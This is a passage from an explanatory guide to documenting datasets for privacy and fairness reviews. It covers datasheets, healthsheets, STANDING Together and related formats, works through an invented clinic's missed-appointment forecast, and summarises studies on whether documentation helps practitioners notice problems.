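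The question about withdrawing consent may affect the design of the file, even if the clinic relies on a legal basis other than consent. If a patient objects, the analyst has to find and delete that patient's rows, which is difficult in a file without names unless each row has a code that matches the booking system. The question about raw data is easier to answer, because the originals remain in the booking system and the analyst doesn't need a second copy.

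Gebru and colleagues note that datasheets may not work well for data that change constantly, as bookings do. The clinic should therefore write its datasheet for the extracted file, which stays the same, and update the datasheet whenever the analyst makes a new extract.

### How the screening questions match the datasheet

The table shows where a datasheet has information related to the privacy, fairness and data-bias questions from the earlier sections. The last column lists what the team must still work out.

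| Screening question | Datasheet group | Still to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Does the idea need personal data? | None | The whole question |
| Which fields does it need, and did the organisation collect them for that purpose? | Motivation, composition, collection | Whether this idea needs each field |
| What could the system infer? | Composition | What a model could conclude from harmless-looking fields |
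| Who else could use the data or the output? | Uses, distribution, maintenance | Who sees the predictions |
| Could a simple rule or aggregate data do the job? | None | The whole question |
| Who is affected? | Composition | People outside the data, such as a patient who shares a flagged patient's slot |
| What harm could each group suffer? | Uses | Harm from the planned action |
| Does the target measure what the team cares about? | Composition, preprocessing | Whether the label suits this purpose |
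| What will people do with the prediction? | None | The whole question |
| Who is missing from the records? | Composition, preprocessing | Whether the missing people are the ones the idea would affect |
| Did staff measure everyone in the same way? | Collection | Differences between groups |
| Who decided the labels, and by what rule? | Composition, collection, preprocessing | Whether staff applied the rule consistently |
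| Have definitions changed? | Collection, maintenance | Changes in what a code means |
| Which past decisions shaped the records? | Uses, in part | The organisation's own part in the outcome |

Three questions have no match because they concern the idea rather than the data. A datasheet describes data and isn't an evaluation of a particular use. It may list unsuitable tasks, but its writers can't foresee every idea. In a screening, the group evaluates a particular use but may never see the data.

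The clinic needs both the screening record and the datasheet to defend its decision on double-booking, which depends on the attendance records being right. If the analyst finds that the attendance records are wrong, the finding belongs in the datasheet under errors. Whoever updates the datasheet should also send any change in the label or the error rates to the people who screened the idea.

Neither document measures how well the finished model works, so the clinic will need tests for that. The documents also leave out patients' views unless somebody asks for them.

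### Part of the clinic's datasheet

These draft answers use the clinic's invented figures. The dates are also invented. Some entries will change when the analyst has checked the records.

| Group | Question, shortened | Draft answer |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why does the dataset exist? | To forecast missed appointments, so that staff can phone patients and offer transport |
| Composition | Is it a sample? | No, it has all 120,000 appointments from 2026. It leaves out people who gave up trying to book |
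| Composition | What is the label? | "Missed" means that the patient neither came nor cancelled, although the clinic kept the appointment open and did nothing beyond sending its usual text reminder |
| Composition | Are there errors? | Possibly. Staff may have recorded some of the clinic's cancellations among the 21,600 missed appointments |
| Composition | Which groups does it identify? | Ten-year age bands. The booking system shows who needs an interpreter (7,200 appointments) or wheelchair transport (600) |
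| Collection | Did patients know? | Not yet. The privacy officer is writing a notice, and nobody may extract records until patients have received it |
| Collection | Has anyone analysed the impact on patients? | Yes, in the data protection impact assessment, attached |
| Preprocessing | What did the clinic change? | It left out sex, language and diagnosis codes, and replaced postcodes with bands of travel time. Rows with no postcode stay in, marked "unknown" |
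| Uses | Which tasks are unsuitable? | Double-booking flagged patients. Choosing which patients to drop. Claiming that a forecast works for wheelchair-transport patients, who have only 150 missed appointments in the file |
| Distribution | Who else will receive it? | Nobody. Other clinics may receive totals |
| Maintenance | How long will the clinic keep it? | Until 31 January 2028, when the analyst deletes it |

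The entry on unsuitable tasks comes almost directly from the screening. Without that entry, a new manager could use the file for double-booking, not knowing that the clinic had already rejected the idea.

If the analyst had filled in the missing postcodes with estimates instead of marking them "unknown", the explanation would belong in the preprocessing entry, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends.

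### Whether a datasheet helps people notice problems

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested this with 23 people who worked with or were studying machine learning. They had to plan a face recognition system for an imaginary chain of jewellery shops that wanted to identify repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. Everyone received the same 171 photos, of which 71% showed men and 89% showed people who appeared to be white. Eleven participants, chosen at random, also received a datasheet. It noted that the photos reflected the users of the website they came from, who were mostly white and male, and that the people in them hadn't necessarily consented.

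The participants worked for about 25 minutes while thinking aloud. Boyd then interviewed them, beginning with general questions and ending with a direct one about ethical or legal issues. The table shows when each person first mentioned an ethical problem.

| First mention | With datasheet | Without datasheet |
|---|---|---|
| While working | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 |
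| After the direct question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

Ten of the eleven participants who had a datasheet opened it, although three at first complained about its length. The one who didn't open it was the only one who never mentioned a problem. Four of the seven who mentioned a problem while working did so as they read the datasheet. All four participants who considered replacing the photos with a different dataset had a datasheet.

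This is encouraging but weak evidence. If datasheets made no difference, the datasheet group would still lead by at least this much about 15% of the time by chance. Bias in face recognition was also a well-known problem, and the sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd. Engineers might be slower to notice a less familiar problem, such as using costs to measure health needs.

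The direct question also worked. By the end of the interview, everyone without a datasheet had mentioned at least one problem, so a screening meeting may achieve much of the same effect by asking. But participants in the study were asked after they had made their plans, and it is easier to name a problem than to change a plan to deal with it.

Boyd's account of participants shows how a datasheet can help or mislead. One took some comfort from the datasheet's existence, supposing that others had already discussed the concerns, but still read it critically. Another dismissed much of it as irrelevant until they read that nobody had analysed the dataset's impact on the people in the photos, and then said, "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable". The datasheet's plain "no" was more useful to this reader than a vague reassurance would have been.

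### What happens when teams write their own

Boyd wrote the datasheet used in her study and was open about the weaknesses of the data. In *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022) looked at what people write about their own data. They asked 14 practitioners at one large technology company to answer the datasheet questions for a dataset they had recently worked with, and interviewed them before and after.

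The participants thought the exercise was useful, mainly for finding data, helping new colleagues and protecting themselves from blame. They did not connect the questions with responsible AI until the interviewers prompted them, some more than once. They cared more about whether they had permission to use a dataset than about whether they should use it.

Many answers were one line long. Five people said there were no tasks the dataset was unsuitable for. Several people objected that they couldn't predict future uses. One saw no reason to speculate about the harm a dataset might do, since people could abuse any data. The same person said, "My job is to ship stuff," and complained that nobody rewarded paperwork.

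Heger and colleagues stress that they were not evaluating datasheets. They gave participants every question at once in a 15-page form, without the advice to adapt the questions or answer them in stages. Ten of the 14 participants chose data that arrive continuously, which the questions don't suit. They all worked at one company in 2020, so habits may differ elsewhere.

Even so, the study suggests that screening should come first. People who have to think of unsuitable uses while filling in the form may write "none", but the clinic's group will have rejected two uses before the analyst opens it. The clinic could also ask a receptionist to read the draft and mark anything unclear, because Heger and colleagues found that authors often left out explanations an outsider would need.

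### Shorter and machine-readable formats

Several later formats serve a similar purpose to datasheets. A data card is a lighter version, which Google first released with a collection of images. *MetaGAI* (2026) describes data cards as focusing on where data come from, how people collected them, whom they represent and what ethical issues they raise. Dataset nutrition labels, modelled on food labels, highlight a dataset's "ingredients" and show alerts about licence restrictions and possible harms, which makes them useful for comparing datasets quickly. Data statements describe language data, with details such as who the speakers are and which variety of a language they use.

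Croissant, by contrast, is a standard set of fields that software can read, so that search tools and websites can compare thousands of datasets. According to *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026), the current version has 30 fields. Ten cover basics such as the name, licence and creator, and 20 cover responsible AI, including limitations and how people collected the data. The dataset platforms Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML support Croissant.

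The machine learning conference NeurIPS now requires Croissant files with responsible AI fields for dataset submissions. Reviewers will see a flag on any submission that lacks them (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026, *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*). A formal standard may follow, since *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026) draws on a first draft from September 2025 that includes a template for datasets.

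The clinic doesn't plan to publish its file, so a datasheet in an ordinary document is enough. Croissant would be more useful to a team searching for public data.

### How complete published documentation is

A team searching for public data will often find its questions unanswered. Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, checked 100 popular datasets on four websites against a list based largely on the datasheet questions. They looked only at each dataset's download page. Very few datasets had more than half of the information on the list. In the table, the rows on identifying people, consent and sensitivity cover only the 38 datasets about people.

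| Information | Share of datasets that had it |
|---|---|
| Tasks people have already used the data for | 95% |
| How people collected the data | 53% |
| How people sampled, cleaned or labelled the data | 39% |
| When people collected the data | 19% |
| Unsuitable uses | 2% |
| Whether anyone could identify individuals or groups | 15% |
| Consent | 5% |
| Whether the data are sensitive | 3% |
| Likely effects on the people in the data | 0% |

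The gaps are largest for the facts that a privacy or fairness screening most needs. These figures are several years old, since the study first appeared at a 2023 conference. Some creators may have put the missing details in a research paper instead.

Papers that introduce datasets contain more information. Arda and colleagues examined 602 of them and found that they covered an average of 19.2 of the 30 Croissant fields. More than 90% discussed the limitations of the data, but fewer than a quarter gave the collection period or described missing data, so a team that wants to know whether definitions changed will often have to ask the creators. A language model extracted the information from 500 of the papers and nobody checked it, but the results were similar for the 102 papers that people did check, which covered an average of 21.7 fields.

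In *TEDI*, Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues (2025) studied the documentation of 114 datasets that include human voices and found that it covered privacy poorly. They counted a dataset as covering consent if its documents answered any one of nine questions about it. Most datasets still failed this generous test, and information about consent was almost entirely absent for data scraped from the internet or derived from another dataset. Hutiri and colleagues point out that even a positive answer shows only that the documents mention a subject, not that the dataset meets an ethical standard.

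Some datasets have no documentation. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that 34.7% of 3,338 datasets had no README, the file that normally describes a dataset. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) examined 554,300 datasets on Hugging Face and found that only 10.2% had a language tag, so a team that filters its search by language will miss most of them.

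Language models could fill some of these gaps. Arda and colleagues tested 24 systems that complete the Croissant fields from a paper. The systems made the most errors on long answers about responsible AI, which depend on details scattered through the paper. Human reviewers also agreed least on some of those fields. No system can recover a fact that the creators never wrote down. Gebru and colleagues also oppose automating datasheets because the creators would lose the chance to reflect. As a compromise, the clinic's analyst could let software fill in the row counts and field names, but write the answers about consent, errors and unsuitable uses by hand.

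A complete datasheet can still describe poor data. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) argues that datasheets and conference checklists lack measurable standards of quality, which may let poor datasets through. The clinic could add a pass mark to the entry on errors in its datasheet. For example, the analyst could check 200 "missed" appointments against the staff diary, and the data would pass if the clinic had cancelled no more than four of them.

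## Healthsheets: what clinical data add

The clinic's datasheet describes bookings. If the clinic's analysts ask for diagnosis codes again, the file will contain clinical records, which have weaknesses that the general datasheet questions don't reveal. A healthsheet adds questions about those weaknesses.

### Why clinical records need their own questions

Clinical staff keep records to treat patients and bill for care, and researchers later reuse them. *A Critical Look at a Critical Care Dataset* (Barlas, 2025) examines this reuse in MIMIC-IV, a widely used collection of records from one Boston hospital. Nurses there often record a 4:23 observation as 4:00, a habit left over from paper charts. Their colleagues know this, but a model trained on the timestamps would treat the rounded times as exact.

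A more serious problem is that a diagnosis appears in the records only if the patient reached a clinician who looked for the illness. Suppose one in ten patients in each of two groups has diabetes, and clinicians have diagnosed 90% of the cases in one group but 60% in the other. The recorded rates are then 9% and 6%, and a model trained on these records would rate the second group as a third less likely to have the disease. Unequal access is common. Barlas reports that at the Boston hospital, the share of inpatients from various non-White groups is 45% to 75% lower than in the surrounding community.

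Barlas cites research at two large Boston hospitals in which the ordering and timing of laboratory tests were more closely related to survival than the results were. Doctors order tests when they are worried, so a model trained on such data partly predicts their judgement, including any tendency to worry less about some patients.

This is another reason for the clinic to leave diagnosis codes out of the forecast. Clinicians have fewer chances to diagnose patients who often miss appointments, so a missing code may mean that the patient is healthy or that nobody has checked.

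### How researchers developed the healthsheet

Rostamzadeh, Mincu and colleagues (2022), in *Healthsheet*, describe how their team at Google Research adapted the datasheet questionnaire. They started by answering the original questions for three public datasets:

- MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the Boston data
- MSOAC, which holds clinical trial data on multiple sclerosis
- Floodlight, which collects smartphone measurements from people with multiple sclerosis.

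The original questions did not fit all of this material. One patient can have several hospital admissions, each with several scans, and the datasheet had no place to describe these layers. Floodlight also keeps growing as people use the app. The researchers drafted a first healthsheet based on these gaps and the literature.

They then discussed the draft with 21 experts, including clinicians, machine learning researchers and privacy specialists. The most common complaint was that basic facts about a dataset were missing or scattered. One participant often couldn't tell whether "sex" meant sex at birth or gender identity. Many also worried about labels, since defining a heart attack by symptoms may identify different patients than defining it by a blood test. Clinicians in particular wanted to know who had been eligible to take part.

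The participants disagreed about a question on the demographics of a dataset's creators. The researchers had included it because funding may reflect who does the research. In the US, for example, cystic fibrosis, which mainly affects White people, receives far more funding than sickle cell disease, which is similarly severe and mainly affects Black people. Most participants wanted to keep the question. Four thought other questions mattered more, and one of them said a cystic fibrosis dataset would still be about cystic fibrosis whoever made it. The researchers kept the question and added one about the creators' expertise.

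All the participants said they would use healthsheets if datasets came with them. They were less sure why anyone would write one, because employers reward publications more than well-documented data. One suggested that a creator might prefer to hide a dataset's oddities.

Finally, the researchers tried to complete the new form for the same three datasets. They had to search websites, code repositories, papers and news articles, and still had to guess who had funded Floodlight. For MIMIC-III, they couldn't find out whether anyone had told the patients about the data collection, who had recorded their ethnicity, or what help was available in other languages. Their answer about which patients the creators had excluded actually describes how a later study selected patients from MIMIC-IV. Rostamzadeh and colleagues recommend that a dataset's owners check every answer.

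This last step shows how little outsiders can learn about even well-known datasets, but not how well the form works for the people who collect the data. The researchers tested the form only on public datasets, and they suggest that involving patients would improve the questions.

### The extra questions, answered for the clinic

Most of the added questions need no data, so the clinic could have answered them before the screening meeting. The answers below are invented.

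| Topic | Question, shortened | Clinic's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Versions and maintenance | Is the dataset fixed or does it keep changing? What differs from earlier versions? | The booking system changes daily. The analyst's file is a fixed copy, and each new extract gets a version number |
| Sensitive attributes | Who assigned each category, and can patients correct it? | Receptionists note at registration who needs an interpreter. Patients have no easy way to change this |
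| Privacy | Do patients know that the clinic uses their demographic details? How does it prevent identification? | They don't know yet, and the privacy officer is writing a notice. Only totals by group leave the booking system |
| Access | In which languages did staff communicate? Could disabled people take part? | Text reminders were in English only. The analyst will ask whether patients could cancel in other languages |
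| Setting | How many sites supplied data? Did different groups use different sites? | One clinic, but a single reception desk handles all interpreter bookings |
| Devices | Which equipment took the measurements? | None that the forecast uses |
| Labels | Is the label definitive or a proxy? Who assigned it, and how often did they agree? | Receptionists choose a status code. Nobody has measured how often they agree |

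The answers about setting and labels are most useful when read together. If the desk for interpreter bookings is stricter about lateness than the others, its rule could explain part of the higher rate of missed visits among patients who need an interpreter. To check, the analyst could describe the same 100 arrivals to a receptionist from each desk and compare the codes they choose.

The question about devices doesn't matter for the clinic, but it is vital for many other medical ideas. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, tend to read too high for people with darker skin. A hospital planning a model to detect worsening patients should ask which devices supplied its readings before it commits to the idea.

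Versions matter when a dataset covers several years. Barlas describes an investigation that tested copies of two commercial algorithms on MIMIC-IV. The copies performed worse over time, partly because the hospital had switched to a new set of diagnosis codes.

Some questions can't be answered until the data are available, such as how each group is distributed and whether results differ between groups. The clinic can require answers to them before going ahead.

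### Matching the screening questions to a healthsheet

This table extends the earlier comparison between the screening questions and the datasheet with a column for the healthsheet.

| Screening question | Datasheet group | What a healthsheet adds |
|---|---|---|
| Does the idea need personal data? | None | Nothing |
| Which fields does it need, and did the organisation collect them for that purpose? | Motivation, composition, collection | Why the creators recorded each demographic category |
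| What could the system infer? | Composition | Warnings about fields that stand in for something else |
| Who else could use the data or the output? | Uses, distribution, maintenance | Versions that other people have made |
| Could a simple rule or aggregate data do the job? | None | Nothing |
| Who is affected? | Composition | The number of patients as well as records |
| What harm could each group suffer? | Uses | Known differences in results between groups |
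| Does the target measure what the team cares about? | Composition, preprocessing | Whether the label is definitive or a proxy, and which definition applies |
| What will people do with the prediction? | None | Nothing |
| Who is missing from the records? | Composition, preprocessing | Entry criteria, languages and access for disabled people |
| Did staff measure everyone in the same way? | Collection | Devices, sites and how they differ by group |
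| Who decided the labels, and by what rule? | Composition, collection, preprocessing | Who the labelers were, their guidelines and how often they agreed |
| Have definitions changed? | Collection, maintenance | Changes between versions and over time |
| Which past decisions shaped the records? | Uses, in part | Nothing direct |

The healthsheet adds most to the questions about data bias. It doesn't help with the three questions about the idea itself.

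### STANDING Together

The STANDING Together recommendations (Standards for Data Diversity, Inclusivity and Generalisability) are an international agreement on how to document and use health data for AI. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 350 people from 58 countries contributed. Negar Rostamzadeh and Katherine Heller helped write both the healthsheet and the recommendations.

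The team used the Delphi method, in which experts vote on proposals in several rounds and comment between them. The first online survey had 194 voters and the second had 106. An item would be dropped only if at least 75% voted to exclude it, and none was. Items were removed only at a two-day meeting, where 26 people cut three and added one. Alderman and colleagues acknowledge that tired survey respondents may have just accepted most items. The process shows what a broad group considers important, but it didn't test whether the recommendations make any AI system fairer.

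Of the 29 recommendations, 18 are for people who create datasets. They overlap with the healthsheet but put more emphasis on bias. One of the 18 is to report how many people fall under "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say". This could matter a great deal at the clinic. If receptionists had left the interpreter field blank for 5% of appointments, 6,000 appointments would be blank, almost as many as the 7,200 known to need an interpreter.

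The other 11 are for people who use the data, and the healthsheet barely covers data use. Developers should identify in advance the groups that might get worse results, report how well the system works for each, and plan how to reduce the risks. A team can identify these groups at the concept stage, as the clinic did when it listed patients who need an interpreter or wheelchair transport.

The recommendations set no format. Alderman and colleagues suggest using them alongside a datasheet or healthsheet, and want teams to explain any item they can't meet rather than tick yes or no.

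### The Healthcare AI Datasheet

*Datasheets for Healthcare AI* (Siddik and Pandit, 2025) presents a form with 55 fields in 10 sections, developed at Dublin City University. It has fields for the likelihood of particular kinds of bias, the risk of re-identification, the laws that apply, any existing impact assessment, and forbidden uses. The clinic could list double-booking as a forbidden use. Software can read the form, so a hospital's systems could look for a "forbidden uses" entry before anyone opens a file.

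The researchers looked on Kaggle and Hugging Face for a real dataset with enough documentation to test the form, but found none suitable. They tested it on hypothetical datasets instead and left trials in hospitals to future work.

Their comparison with earlier forms is also weak. They write that they found no approach designed for clinical data, although the healthsheet had appeared three years earlier. Their table marks the original datasheet as having nothing on demographics, but one of the datasheet's questions covers them. The legal fields are the most useful addition for a European team.

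### The Data Artifacts Glossary

A form completed once will not include problems discovered later. In *The Data Artifacts Glossary*, Gameiro, Woite and colleagues (2025) propose a public list of known biases in a dataset, which users can add to and reviewers check. The group is based largely at the MIT laboratory that produces MIMIC, and the glossary's first version covers MIMIC-IV.

The glossary sorts problems into four categories: missing patients, inaccurate measurements, uneven data collection, and everything else. According to one entry, staff measured blood glucose more often in patients who were male, Hispanic, Black or proficient in English. According to another, Asian, Black and Hispanic patients received invasive ventilation less often than similarly ill White patients. A model that learned who needs a ventilator from records of who received one would repeat that difference.

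Each entry can include a workaround. For example, pulse oximeters are less accurate on darker skin, so a researcher might use oxygen measurements from blood samples instead.

The glossary depends on volunteers, and the project's code repository, *The Bias Glossary*, invites people who work with MIMIC to report the biases they find. Gameiro and colleagues tried the structure on one dataset and give no example of a team that changed a model because of an entry. The clinic could still copy the idea with little effort by adding a dated list of problems to its datasheet, recording who found each one and what the analyst did about it.

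### Who has taken these up

STANDING Together has the most official support. Laws and Cockburn's *Data Fit for Health Equity* (2025) lists the UK and Australian medical device regulators and the UK's Medical Research Council among the organisations that have acknowledged it. The University of Birmingham's *New Recommendations to Increase Transparency and Tackle Potential Bias in Medical AI* adds that an independent UK review of equity in medical devices and the government's response to it both cited the recommendations. The university hosted the project, so it has an interest in reporting its success.

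*Avoiding algorithmic bias* (2023), the AI and Digital Regulations Service's guidance for developers of health technology in Britain, recommends reading STANDING Together but describes its own advice as best practice and not a legal requirement. That version was still online in July 2026. A UK commission on regulating AI in healthcare published its proposals in September 2026, and Alastair Denniston, who co-wrote STANDING Together, helped to launch them (*Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, 2026). The government will respond separately, so the proposals don't yet bind anyone.

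EASE's *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (2025), a notice for science editors, describes the recommendations as useful for handling manuscripts. The notice may encourage editors to ask authors for documentation, but it doesn't oblige them to.

Laws and Cockburn argue that hospitals that learn continuously from their own data are well placed to adopt the STANDING Together recommendations, but they don't name any that have done so. Their example, a tool for detecting when pregnant women are becoming seriously ill, shows only what a hospital could do. Laws helped to write the recommendations, and both authors acknowledge a shortage of tools for putting them into practice.

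### What the extra detail costs

Rostamzadeh and colleagues described their form as long when they asked the experts whether it was worth the effort. One expert accepted that a detailed document was fair for a public dataset, as long as it didn't become the most time-consuming part of the project. Alderman and colleagues recognise that small teams may struggle to find the time and money, and want research funders to help.

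For a file of bookings, the clinic doesn't need the full form. It can add the seven topics above to its datasheet and skip the detail on devices. A hospital that wants to share scans or test results with other developers has more reason to complete a full healthsheet, because those developers can't easily ask its staff about the data.

Only the people who collected the data can answer some questions about it. MIMIC-IV, for example, has a field showing that staff attached a warning to a measurement, but Barlas found no explanation of what the warnings were about. The clinic should ask its receptionists now how they used each status code, because it plans to keep the file until January 2028 and some receptionists may have left by then.

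Detail can also put patients at risk. Alderman and colleagues note, for example, that people in some countries could be imprisoned if a dataset revealed their sexual orientation. They advise publishing totals instead of individual entries when a characteristic could identify or endanger someone.

Protecting patients' privacy can hide bias. MIMIC-IV's creators shifted each patient's dates by a random amount, which makes it harder to see how care changed from year to year. They also removed the "Social History" section from doctors' notes. Barlas points out that this makes it hard to study how patients' living conditions affect their health.

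The clinic's healthsheet could list every language its patients speak, which would help readers judge whom the data cover. But if only one patient speaks a particular language, the list could reveal that this person attends the clinic. The clinic should publish only the total number of appointments that need an interpreter and keep the full list in the booking system, where the staff who arrange interpreters already use it.
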